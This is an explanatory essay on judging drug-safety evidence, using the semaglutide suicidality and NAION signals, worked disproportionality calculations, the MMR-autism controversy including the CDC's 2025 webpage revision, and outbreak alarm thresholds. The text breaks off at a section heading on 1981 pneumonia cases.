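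Studies with comparison groups followed within months. *Association of semaglutide with risk of suicidal ideation in a real-world cohort* (Wang, Volkow, Berger and colleagues, 2024) used health records to compare semaglutide with other weight-loss drugs. HealthDay's *Risk for Suicidal Ideation Not Increased With Semaglutide* reports hazard ratios of 0.27 for first-time suicidal thoughts and 0.44 for recurrent ones among 240,618 overweight or obese patients. A hazard ratio of 0.27 means that semaglutide users developed suicidal thoughts at about a quarter of the rate of patients on the other drugs. A second analysis, of 1.6 million people with diabetes, gave similar results.

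Semaglutide probably does not prevent three quarters of suicidal thoughts. Other weight-loss drugs also carry suicidality warnings, and doctors may choose different drugs for patients with depression. The study is better evidence against a large harm than for a benefit.

In January, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) reported that it had found no link between the drugs and suicidal thoughts or actions in reports, trials or observational studies. But so few trial participants had such thoughts or actions that the FDA said it could not "definitively rule out" a small risk. After considering Wang, Volkow and colleagues' results and an EMA study, the European committee concluded in April that the evidence did not support a causal link. It left the product information unchanged (EMA, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024*,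 2024).

### Disproportionality analysis

Four months later, Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, reported a new signal for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts, which they said needed "urgent clarification". They searched the World Health Organization's database of 36 million reports of suspected side effects. Their method, disproportionality analysis, tests whether an event makes up a larger share of reports for one drug than for others. It compares shares of reports because such databases do not record how many people took each drug.

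Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 concern the drug of interest.

| | Reports that mention the event | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 997,000 | 998,000 |

Analysts use three measures:

- proportional reporting ratio (PRR) = (20 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 998,000) ≈ 10
- reporting odds ratio (ROR) = (20 ÷ 1,980) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 997,000) ≈ 10.1
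- information component (IC) = log₂((20 + 0.5) ÷ (2.04 + 0.5)) ≈ 3

If the event were equally common in the reports for every drug, 2,000 reports would be expected to include 2.04 that mention it (2,000 × 1,020 ÷ 1,000,000), since 1,020 of the million reports do. An IC of 3 corresponds to 2³, or eight times the expected number. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers pulls the ratio towards 1, which matters most when reports are few. A single report where 0.01 were expected is 100 times the expected number, but its IC is only about 1.6, equivalent to a ratio of about three.

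For the ROR, analysts usually declare a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is above 1. For the IC, the lower end must be above 0. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile* (Popa Ilie, Butuca and colleagues, 2025) applies a common rule for the PRR, which requires more than two reports, a PRR above 2 and a chi-square statistic above 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected. The example passes easily, with an ROR interval of about 6.5 to 15.7 and a chi-square of about 159.

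A harmless drug can also pass this test, and a harmful one can fail it, partly because the calculation leaves out the number of users. If patients sent in another 2,000 reports about the same drug, all of nausea, the 20 reports would make up 0.5% of the drug's total instead of 1%. The PRR would fall from 10 to 5 even though the risk of the event had not changed. Similarly, semaglutide's ROR of 0.10 for completed suicide in the WHO data does not mean that it prevents 90% of suicides.

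Publicity alone can create a signal. Semaglutide's signal for suicidal thoughts was much weaker than the one in the example, with 94 reports and an ROR of 1.45 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.77). The database totals imply that about 65 reports were expected, so the signal consists of about 29 extra reports worldwide. The data ran until 30 August 2023, seven weeks after EMA's review became news. Members of the public sent almost half of the reports on semaglutide and suicidality. The study does not show how many reports arrived in those seven weeks, but news coverage could plausibly have prompted the extra 29.

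Confounding by indication occurs when the condition doctors prescribe a drug for, or something that goes with that condition, also causes the event. For example, people taking a drug for obesity may be more prone to depression than people taking an antibiotic. Schoretsanitis and colleagues therefore compared semaglutide with other drugs for the same conditions. The ROR rose to 3.9 against the diabetes drug metformin and 4.2 against the weight-loss drug orlistat. This counts against confounding by indication, but both older drugs were getting far less publicity in 2023, so the comparison may have made the bias from publicity worse. When the researchers left out patients also taking antidepressants, the ROR fell to 1.28 and the IC no longer passed its threshold.

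Running hundreds of comparisons, which an analyst can do in an afternoon, produces further false alarms. Popa Ilie and colleagues tested 593 kinds of event for osilodrostat, a drug that lowers the hormone cortisol, and 83 met the threshold for a signal. If each test had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone could account for about 15 of them. Many of the 83 were changes in cortisol, the drug's intended effect, but the list also included rib fractures and COVID-19. COVID-19 would look disproportionately common in reports for any drug launched in 2020, as osilodrostat was, because those reports date from the pandemic and afterwards, while the database also holds reports from many earlier years.

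### How much a report-based signal should count

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 399 pairs of drugs and events already classified as real or false side effects. The standard ROR analysis flagged 106 of the 165 real side effects (64%) and 17 of the 234 false ones (7%). A signal therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 (64% divided by 7%), which would raise a prior probability of 1% to about 8%. The absence of a signal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, so it is only modest evidence of safety.

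These figures are probably too favourable for newly suspected side effects, because the real side effects in the test were already established. Many were listed on drug labels, and doctors know to look for them. The results also depended on the analyst's choices. When Khouri and colleagues included drugs that the patient was taking but nobody suspected, the false-alarm rate rose to 38% and the likelihood ratio fell to about 2. They ran seven versions of the analysis, and almost 60% of the pairs produced a signal in some versions but not others. A researcher who ran all seven could publish whichever result looked most interesting.

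Comparisons of RORs with better evidence have given mixed results. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, describe a study that compared RORs for 125 side effects of six drugs with estimates from Cochrane reviews, which systematically combine studies of a treatment. The two correlated only weakly. A second study found good agreement with observational research for 15 side effects, but its researchers had picked effects that European regulators had already acted on, so the agreement does not show how the method performs when it is still unknown whether a drug causes a side effect.

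Liraglutide had an ROR of 3.26 for suicidal thoughts in the FDA's database but 1.04 in the WHO's larger one. Its weight-loss trials had recorded suicidal thoughts as a side effect in 9 of 3,384 people on the drug and 2 of 1,941 on placebo. The rate was 2.6 times as high on the drug, but that figure is based on 11 people and could easily be chance. An analysis of what appear to be the same 5,325 participants used a standard questionnaire about suicidality. It found suicidal thoughts in 1.0% of both groups, several times as many people as had been recorded through side-effect reports.

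### The FDA withdraws a warning

Later studies looked at suicidal acts as well as thoughts. A Swedish and Danish study from September 2024, *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death*, compared people starting GLP-1 drugs with people starting SGLT2 inhibitors, another type of diabetes drug. The first group had 77 suicides and the second had 71, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (0.83 to 1.88). This result alone is not very reassuring, because the interval for the absolute difference extends to 16 extra deaths per 100,000 patient-years. The Danish study *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts*, from April 2026, also counted attempts. Its hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.57 to 1.52) against SGLT2 inhibitors and 0.58 (0.37 to 0.91) against DPP-4 inhibitors, a third type of diabetes drug.

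By then the FDA had pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It had also used Sentinel, its network of insurance and health records, to compare 1.16 million people starting GLP-1 drugs with 1.08 million starting SGLT2 inhibitors, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. On 13 January the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove the suicidality warnings from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, the weight-loss version of the related drug tirzepatide.

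The FDA put those warnings on the three products when it first approved them because patients on older weight-loss drugs had reported suicidal thoughts, not because of the Icelandic reports. Ozempic contains the same substance as Wegovy but never carried the warning, because the FDA had approved it for diabetes.

The later studies rule out a substantial increase in suicidality among typical users. They are less informative about people with serious psychiatric illness, because trials usually exclude patients who are already suicidal. In the Swedish and Danish study, the hazard ratio for people with a psychiatric history was also 1.25, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 2.02.

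### A cluster of eye injuries

The second signal concerned non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which reduced blood flow damages the optic nerve. Patients suddenly and painlessly lose vision in one eye, sometimes permanently. NAION affects 2.3 to 10.2 of every 100,000 people over 50 each year.

Neuro-ophthalmologists at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a Boston hospital, noticed a cluster of cases among patients taking semaglutide and searched their clinic's records. Hathaway and colleagues published the results in July 2024. The review *Semaglutide and the Retina* gives the counts, and Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the hazard ratios and their confidence intervals.

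| Patients | NAION on semaglutide | NAION on other drugs | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 17 of 194 | 6 of 516 | 4.28 (1.62–11.29) |
| Overweight or obese | 20 of 361 | 3 of 618 | 7.64 (2.21–26.36) |

The estimated three-year risk for people with diabetes on semaglutide was 8.9%, or roughly 3,000 cases per 100,000 people a year. This is hundreds of times the normal rate, because everyone in the study had been referred to a specialist clinic for eye trouble. Referral could also distort the ratios. If doctors tended to refer semaglutide users for sudden loss of vision and other patients for double vision, NAION would appear more common among semaglutide users even if the drug were harmless. Hathaway and colleagues matched the groups on age, sex, blood pressure, sleep apnoea and other risk factors, but matching cannot correct for differences in why people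 came to the clinic.

Other researchers then looked for the association in whole populations. *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* (Grauslund, Taha and colleagues, 2024) followed everyone in Denmark with type 2 diabetes. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) used 14 databases covering 37.1 million adults with diabetes and found a small increase in risk. Two reviews, *Beyond efficacy* and *The science of safety*, summarise further studies, and Pharmacy Times reports the FDA's analysis of Sentinel data.

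| Study population | Comparison | Relative risk of NAION (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 424,152 people with diabetes | Semaglutide v no semaglutide | 2.19 (1.54–3.12) |
| Denmark and Norway | Semaglutide v SGLT2 inhibitors | 2.81 |
| People over 65 with diabetes | Semaglutide v other treatment | 1.39 (1.13–1.72) |
| US military health system, people with diabetes | Semaglutide v non-GLP-1 drugs | 0.36 (0.25–0.51) |
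| FDA Sentinel, people with diabetes | All GLP-1 drugs v SGLT2 inhibitors | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) |
| FDA Sentinel, people with diabetes | All GLP-1 drugs v DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) |

Most of these estimates are above 1, and all are well below Hathaway's. Small first studies are likely to overestimate an effect, because those that find a small one attract little attention. The military study's odds ratio of 0.36 is the outlier. It would mean that semaglutide prevents almost two thirds of cases, which is hard to believe, and it probably reflects differences between the groups. The Sentinel ratios may be low because they combine all GLP-1 drugs, which would dilute an effect specific to semaglutide.

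Even a doubled risk is small in absolute terms. In Denmark the rate was 22.8 per 100,000 patient-years with semaglutide and 9.3 without it, or about one extra case for every 7,400 patient-years. Part of this crude difference may be due to semaglutide users having more risk factors to begin with.

### Regulators disagree about which drugs to label

The EMA's safety committee took a position on NAION on 6 June 2025, according to the review *Beyond Glycemic Control*. A law-firm blog post, *Risk of NAION With Semaglutide Medicines is 2 Times Higher Than SGLT2i*, reports that the committee recommended listing NAION as a "very rare" side effect of semaglutide, affecting up to 1 in 10,000 users. In October 2025, advisers to the TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, concluded that the evidence might support the signal for semaglutide but not for tirzepatide or dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug. Britain's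 regulator, the MHRA, published its own notice, *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)*, in February 2026.

The FDA acted on 9 November 2026, 17 months after the EMA, and went further. Its *MedWatch Alert* (2026) announced that every GLP-1 drug must carry a warning of a "potential increased risk". Pharmacy Times reports that the FDA pooled 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients and found only 15 probable cases of NAION, 10 on GLP-1 drugs and 5 on placebo. The rates were 6.4 per 100,000 patient-years on the drugs and 3.8 in the comparison groups, a ratio of 1.7. With so few cases, a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.6 to 4.9. If GLP-1 drugs doubled the risk, the pooled trials would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

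The FDA found no mechanism in animal data that would explain how GLP-1 drugs could cause NAION. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) mentions rapid correction of high blood sugar as a possible mechanism, but notes that patients taking GLP-1 drugs usually have risk factors for NAION anyway. Fairly good evidence associates semaglutide with NAION in people with diabetes, although nobody has proved that the drug is the cause. The signal for the other GLP-1 drugs is closer to unresolved. The FDA included them in its warning because doctors have reported cases with every marketed product and because its pooled analyses covered the whole class. A class-wide warning also discourages patients from assuming that switching to another GLP-1 drug removes the risk.

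### What could have told the signals apart in July 2024?

A person who asked an AI assistant about both risks in July 2024 would have found more official material on suicidal thoughts than on NAION. EMA and the FDA had both investigated suicidal thoughts, Wegovy's US label carried a warning about them, and regulators had collected about 150 reports before the first statement. The evidence on NAION was a single paper with 37 cases among semaglutide users at one clinic. An assistant that ranked the two risks by the number of reports or by the US label would have wrongly placed suicidal thoughts above NAION.

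The most useful difference between the two signals was how well researchers had already tested them. By July 2024, several studies capable of finding an increase in suicidal thoughts had failed to find one. In liraglutide's weight-loss trials, 1% of people in each group had such thoughts, and at that rate these trials alone had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a doubling. Nobody had yet published a comparable test for NAION, and individual trials had recorded few cases or none. Trials had not shown either risk, but this was real evidence against an increase in suicidal thoughts and almost no evidence against an increase in NAION.

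Publicity could also affect reports of suicidal thoughts more easily than diagnoses of sudden vision loss. Whether people report suicidal thoughts depends partly on whether anyone asks and whether they connect the thoughts with a drug. An eye specialist examining a patient with sudden vision loss can see the swollen optic nerve, and the Boston study counted diagnoses in clinic records rather than relying on people to send in reports. Publicity could not have produced those diagnoses, though it could have influenced who came to the clinic.

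This evidence still left it uncertain whether semaglutide causes NAION. Many specialists treated the Boston study as a reason for further research, which was fair given its selected patients. The cases also had no distinguishing mark like the antibody in the vaccine patients, and diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea cause NAION without any drug. Someone who started with a 2% probability that semaglutide causes NAION, and judged the Boston results ten times as likely if it does as if it does not, would have reached about 17%. A more sceptical reader who judged them only three times as likely would have reached about 6%. At either probability, it made sense to tell users to get urgent help for sudden loss of vision in one eye, which is good advice whatever the cause, but not to tell most patients to stop a drug that was controlling their diabetes. The decision was harder for someone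 who had already lost sight in one eye to NAION, since another episode could leave them blind. According to epocrates, two American eye-specialist societies advised doctors in May 2026 to discuss the possible risk with such patients before they start or continue treatment.

### Most signals never get a test

Researchers ran large studies of both GLP-1 signals within three years because millions of people take the drugs and regulators were under pressure to respond. Such rapid follow-up is unusual. Loke and colleagues searched for disproportionality analyses published from 2017 to 2021 that claimed to have found new side effects, and identified 56 signals for 24 drugs. Other papers had cited these analyses a median of seven times. In June 2023, they looked for follow-up studies and found none that confirmed any of the 56 signals. One cohort study contradicted a signal for miscarriage with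 antiviral drugs.

An earlier review by the same group followed 63 published case reports of suspected side effects. Almost six years after publication, controlled studies had supported three of the suspicions, and nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail. The share that were real side effects could be as low as 5% if all 52 untested suspicions were wrong, and would be at least 87% if all 52 were right. The review's data don't narrow this range, and the few suspicions that researchers chose to test were probably not typical.

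For signals like these, "unconfirmed" therefore mostly means "untested". If only one signal in 56 gets a follow-up study, a real side effect has about a 98% chance of remaining unconfirmed, compared with 100% for a false one. That likelihood ratio of 0.98 lowers a probability of 8% to 7.9%. Loke and colleagues may have missed some follow-up work, and companies or regulators may have examined some signals without publishing the results, but a patient or an AI assistant searching the literature would still find no answer.

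## The MMR vaccine and autism, 1998 to 2026

Few suspected side effects have had as much follow-up as autism from the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. A 1998 paper on 12 children made the suspicion widely known. Two later studies of almost 1.2 million Danish children contradicted it. But in November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based.

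### Twelve children at a London hospital

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a case series in *The Lancet* with 12 colleagues. It described 12 children who had come to the hospital's bowel clinic with intestinal symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the first behavioural symptoms to MMR. According to the review *Vaccine Myth-Buster*, Wakefield theorised that the measles virus in the vaccine inflamed the bowel, which then let harmful proteins enter the blood and reach the brain.

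A careful reader could see the series' main weaknesses at once: it had no comparison group, and its only link to the vaccine was timing. The review *Vaccine Safety* points out that signs of autism normally appear at about the age when children receive MMR. Many parents will therefore notice them soon after the injection even if the vaccine is harmless.

A rough calculation shows how many children would first show signs of autism soon after the MMR vaccine by coincidence. Suppose 600,000 British toddlers had the vaccine each year, 1 in 1,000 of them were autistic, and parents were equally likely to notice the first signs in any of the 24 months between the first and third birthdays. About 25 of the 600 autistic children would then show their first signs in the month after vaccination. Britain had used MMR for almost ten years by 1998, long enough for about 250 such coincidences. A hospital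 that attracted worried parents could easily have found eight of them.

As a distinguishing mark, the bowel symptoms were much weaker evidence than the antibodies in the AstraZeneca patients, because children at a bowel clinic were bound to have bowel symptoms, whereas those patients could have tested negative. Under the theory, the bowel symptoms should also have come first, but in the eight children they began after the signs of autism.

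There were still reasons to investigate. Natural measles can infect the brain, and MMR contains a live, weakened measles virus. Someone who gave the theory a 1% chance beforehand, and judged the case series twice as likely if the theory was true as if it was false, would have raised that chance to about 2%. Wakefield and colleagues wrote that they had not proved an association. Early studies found no link, but Madsen, Hviid and colleagues judged in *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2002) that none had enough statistical power to detect one. A doctor who said "no evidence" in 1999 could not yet have meant that good studies had found no link.

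### What came out later

Readers in 1998 did not know that Wakefield had received money from a lawyer who hoped to sue the vaccine's manufacturers, or that some of the children had connections to the lawyer's office. If families reached the study partly because they already blamed MMR, one would expect a high proportion of the parents to blame it whether or not the vaccine causes autism.

Some of the clinical details were false as well. Three of the 12 children had never received an autism diagnosis, according to the review *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder*. Wakefield's paper described all 12 as developing normally before vaccination, but medical records showed earlier concerns about several of them. Ten of the 12 co-authors retracted the paper's interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in 2010, and Britain's medical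 regulator struck Wakefield off the register the same year.

The misconduct reduces the paper's likelihood ratio to about 1, so the probability that MMR causes autism returns to its prior of 1%. It does not fall below that, because a dishonest study can still reach a true conclusion. An assistant that tells a worried parent "that study was fraudulent" has explained why one piece of evidence is worthless, but it has not given the evidence against the claim, which is that other researchers tested it properly and found no link.

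### The Danish cohorts

Denmark gives every resident an identification number, which allows researchers to link each child's vaccinations to a national register of psychiatric diagnoses. Madsen and colleagues did this for 537,303 children born from 1991 to 1998, counting each child as unvaccinated until the injection and vaccinated afterwards. General practitioners had reported the vaccinations to get paid, before any autism diagnosis was made, so the data did not depend on parents' memories. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism.

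| Cohort and group | Rate of autism, vaccinated v unvaccinated (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 2002, autistic disorder | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| 2002, other autism spectrum disorders | 0.83 (0.65–1.07) |
| 2019, all children | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
| 2019, diagnosis recorded at least twice | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| 2019, girls | 0.79 (0.64–0.97) |
| 2019, children with an autistic sibling | 1.15 (0.71–1.87) |

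The first cohort's results were consistent with up to a 24% increase in autistic disorder, and the second's with up to a 2% increase in autism. About 99 in every 10,000 children in the second cohort received a diagnosis during the study, so a 2% increase would mean about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 vaccinated children.

The 2019 result is stronger evidence against a large effect of MMR on autism than against a small one. If MMR raised the rate of autism by 20%, the observed ratio of 0.93 would be about a million times less likely than if the vaccine had no effect. If the increase were 5%, the observed ratio would be about 0.11 times as likely as with no effect, which is substantial evidence against an increase of that size. For a 1% increase, it would be 0.7 times as likely, which is only weak evidence against it.

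These figures allow only for chance. Taken literally, the result for girls would mean that MMR prevents a fifth of autism cases in girls. That is probably a chance finding among many subgroup comparisons, but some parents may also have postponed vaccinating a child who already seemed to be developing unusually, which would move autistic children into the unvaccinated group and tend to hide any harm. If such a bias had lowered the overall ratio by a tenth, the upper limit would be about 1.13, or 13 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. Even then, a large effect would be very hard to reconcile with the data.

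Critics of the first cohort objected that MMR might trigger autism only in susceptible children. The 2019 study tested this, with mixed success. Only 838 children had an autistic sibling when follow-up began, and the confidence interval for this group does not exclude an 87% increase in risk. Hviid and colleagues also found no increase among children with a high risk score, which they based on parents' ages, birth weight and similar factors. But the score predicted autism only slightly better than chance, with a C-statistic of 0.57 (0.5 is chance).

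The overall result answers the objection better because it does not require researchers to identify the vulnerable children. Suppose 1 child in 500 had a hidden vulnerability and MMR made all of them autistic. That would add 20 diagnoses per 10,000 children and raise the ratio for the whole population to about 1.2, which is well outside the interval even with an allowance for bias. A vulnerability affecting 1 child in 10,000 would go undetected, so the study limits how many children MMR could harm but cannot show that the number is zero.

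Cases also did not cluster after vaccination. Madsen and colleagues found three cases of autistic disorder diagnosed within six months of the injection, a relative risk of 0.39 (0.11 to 1.32). Early clustering would be easy to miss because diagnosis often comes years after the first signs. But Hviid and colleagues checked each of the first four years after vaccination and the period after that, and found no increase in any of them.

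### Why thousands of parental reports added little

Many parents remained convinced that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and more than 5,000 families in the United States filed compensation claims alleging this. Together, so many reports can seem like evidence of a link, even if each one is weak.

Suppose 200 parents report that their child's autism began within a month of MMR vaccination. An assistant treats each report as very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, and multiplies the ratios. The combined ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which raises the assistant's estimate of the probability that MMR causes autism from 0.1% to about 95%.

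As with the migraine tablet, the multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. This means that, whether we assume the vaccine is harmful or harmless, one parent's report should not make another's more likely. A newspaper story or a lawyer's advertisement breaks this condition by prompting many families to reconsider the same coincidence at once.

It is better to treat the 200 reports as a single observation. In the British example, a harmless vaccine produces about 250 coincidences in ten years, so 200 reports would appear if 80% of those families came forward. If the vaccine instead increased autism by 20%, with all the extra cases starting within a month of vaccination, 1,200 more families would have the same story, and 200 reports would appear if 14% of the 1,450 came forward. Nobody knows what share of families report, and after heavy publicity either figure is believable.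 If the 200 reports are 10% more likely when the vaccine causes autism than when it is harmless, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.1, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.1% to 0.11%.

A count of 2,000 would be too high to be coincidence, but only if the dates were reliable. Parents who have read that autism follows MMR within weeks may sincerely remember their own child's history that way. Researchers therefore looked for features that a real effect should produce. The review *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* describes a 2001 study by Fombonne and Chakrabarti of children who had lost skills they once had, the pattern Wakefield attributed to MMR. Such losses affected 18.4% of autistic children in a sample from before the vaccine's introduction and 15.6% in a later one. Parents of children who had lost skills first became concerned an average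 of 248 days after MMR, compared with 272 days for parents of other autistic children, a difference that chance could explain.

The belief has persisted despite these studies. CIDRAP's *Almost 1 in 4 Americans believe misinformation about cause of autism* reports a survey of 30,288 US adults in which 27% blamed childhood vaccines for autism. The article says there is "no evidence to support those claims". For MMR, this means that large studies found no effect. Some other childhood vaccines have been studied much less, and the CDC's new argument relies on this difference.

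### The argument that nobody has ruled it out

Until November 2025 the CDC's website stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) reports. The agency replaced the page on 19 November. Its parent department was by then under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines. The argument in CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* can be set out in six steps:

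1. Federal law requires agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish, so the CDC should assert only what the evidence supports.
2. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a claim about all vaccines, so it needs evidence about all of them.
3. No studies support the claim that the vaccines given in the first year of life do not cause autism.
4. The MMR studies are observational, so they cannot prove causation, and they fail to account for vulnerable children.
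5. Studies have therefore not ruled out a link.
6. If studies have not ruled out a link, it is not evidence-based to say that there is none.

The best case for the page rests on the second and third steps. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found no data on whether the whooping cough vaccine then in use was related to autism. In 2012 it judged the evidence on the newer combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. The MMR cohorts cannot fill this gap because most children in both groups had already received other vaccines. Yet the old page stated, as Good Morning America quotes it, that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD". A defender can fairly say this wording extended the strong evidence about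 MMR to vaccines that researchers had tested far less.

The third step is still overstated. Hviid and colleagues' cohort included 11,571 children who had received none of the early combined vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio and the bacterium Hib. Their rate of autism was 1.17 times that of vaccinated children (0.98 to 1.38). If those vaccines raised the rate by 20%, the unvaccinated children should have had about 0.83 times the vaccinated children's rate. The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the families, so it is weak evidence against harm.

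The CDC also mentions a large Danish study that found no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders with vaccines containing aluminium. It contrasts this with a figure from the supplementary tables, a 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. Anyone who searches enough subgroups will find results like this by chance. In the MMR data, for example, girls appear to benefit from vaccination, but the CDC does not suggest giving MMR to prevent autism.

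The CDC concedes that official reviews found no association between MMR and autism "with a high strength of evidence". Its objections to the studies are weaker than they look. It warns that Danish results may not apply to American children because the vaccination schedules differ. This matters for the schedule as a whole, but Madsen and colleagues note that the MMR vaccine in their study was identical to the American one. The CDC also objects that the studies are observational. Such studies can miss a small effect, as the calculations above show, but they can provide strong evidence against a large one. The CDC also applies this objection unevenly, since it treats the parallel rise in autism and in the number of infant vaccines as a reason for concern, although that correlation is observational too and far cruder than a cohort study.

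The sixth step is the decisive error. No study can reduce the largest harm its data leave possible to zero, so by this standard the CDC could never say that anything does not cause autism. A claim is evidence-based if the evidence supports it well enough for its purpose, and the evidence on MMR clearly does. For the other infant vaccines, a more accurate page would have said that researchers had found no good evidence of harm but had tested them less directly.

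Scientific organisations rejected the CDC's change to its website. A World Health Organization vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that the evidence showed no causal link. FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, wrote that the new page was itself misleading, because rigorous studies had repeatedly failed to find a link.

### A heading and a footnote

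The new page kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", and added an asterisk. As of April 2026, according to its footnote, the heading remained because of CDC's agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican doctor who chairs the Senate health committee. In July, Cassidy asked Erica Schwartz, the nominee to lead the CDC, whether she would remove officials who were trying to link vaccines to autism. Aboulenein (2026) reports in *Senator backs Trump CDC pick Schwartz, boosting path to confirmation* that Schwartz would not say whether she would defy Kennedy, but Cassidy later backed her.

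The CDC changed the page again around that time. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, noted that the main claim was still there. In early September the heading and the six-step argument remained, and the footnote now stated that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism. That is true, but it isn't evidence either way about MMR, because researchers can rule out one possible cause without knowing the actual causes.

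President Trump had already signed an executive order on 10 August calling for separate measles, mumps and rubella injections, which Wakefield had recommended in 1998. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics replied that there was "no new evidence to justify significant changes to childhood immunization guidance". *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reported that legal experts doubted the order could change the vaccination schedule by itself. A week later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

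### When an official body departs from the research

After November 2025 the CDC and most experts no longer agreed about vaccines and autism. An assistant that repeated the CDC's position would have suddenly reversed its answer, even though no major new study of MMR had appeared.

An official statement is evidence to the extent that the agency would have said something different if the facts were different. The EMA listed clots with low platelets as a side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine after new cases and antibody tests, so an assistant was right to change its answer. When the CDC revised its statement, it cited no new study showing that MMR causes autism. Kennedy had also promoted the link for years before taking office, so the revision was about as likely whether or not the link is real, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. The CDC's earlier statement was right about MMR, but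 by the same test it added little to the cohort studies it was based on.

An assistant could abuse this reasoning by dismissing any official change it disagreed with as political, including a justified warning that appeared after its training data ended. It has to check what evidence the agency gives for the change, and a system without access to current sources often cannot do that. Such a system might also tell a parent that the CDC says there is no link, as the agency did for years but no longer does.

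Looking up the CDC page does not fully solve the problem, because accurate quotations from it can contradict each other. A search tool that extracts the heading would return "Vaccines do not cause autism", while one that extracts the first key point would return the opposite message.

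## Early reports and official statements in outbreaks

Waiting for better evidence usually does more harm in an outbreak than with a drug. A harmful drug injures a roughly constant share of its users, but one infected person can infect several others, so cases may double several times while researchers collect data. Health agencies therefore constantly watch for outbreaks, and their officials often have to make public statements within days of the first reports.

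### Counting cases and collecting rumours

Health agencies watch for outbreaks in two ways. Indicator-based surveillance counts cases of known diseases, usually from laboratory results or doctors' diagnoses, and raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. Event-based surveillance collects reports of anything unusual from clinicians, news articles and online posts, and staff investigate those that look serious. Agencies can't count cases of a disease that has not yet been identified, and *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 paper, notes that counting works for confirmed cases but may miss new threats.

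A common alarm threshold is the normal weekly average plus three standard deviations. Suppose a district averages 4 cases of food poisoning a week, with a standard deviation of 2. The alarm sounds when a week has more than 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 cases. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, chance alone produces more than 10 cases in 0.28% of weeks, or about once in seven years.

That is tolerable for one district and one disease. But a national agency that watches 50 diseases in 100 districts has 5,000 such series, and would get about 14 false alarms every week. Changing the threshold helps only at a price:

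| Alarm sounds above | False alarms a week in 5,000 series | Chance of detecting an outbreak that doubles cases, in any one week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases | 107 | 41% |
| 10 cases | 14 | 18% |
| 12 cases | 1.4 | 6% |

With a threshold of 10, an alarm is about 65 times as likely during such an outbreak as in a normal week. But if one series in 5,000 has an outbreak, an alarm raises the probability of an outbreak from 0.02% to only 1.3%, so somebody still has to call the district and ask what the patients have in common.

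### Five cases of pneumonia in Los Angeles, 1981

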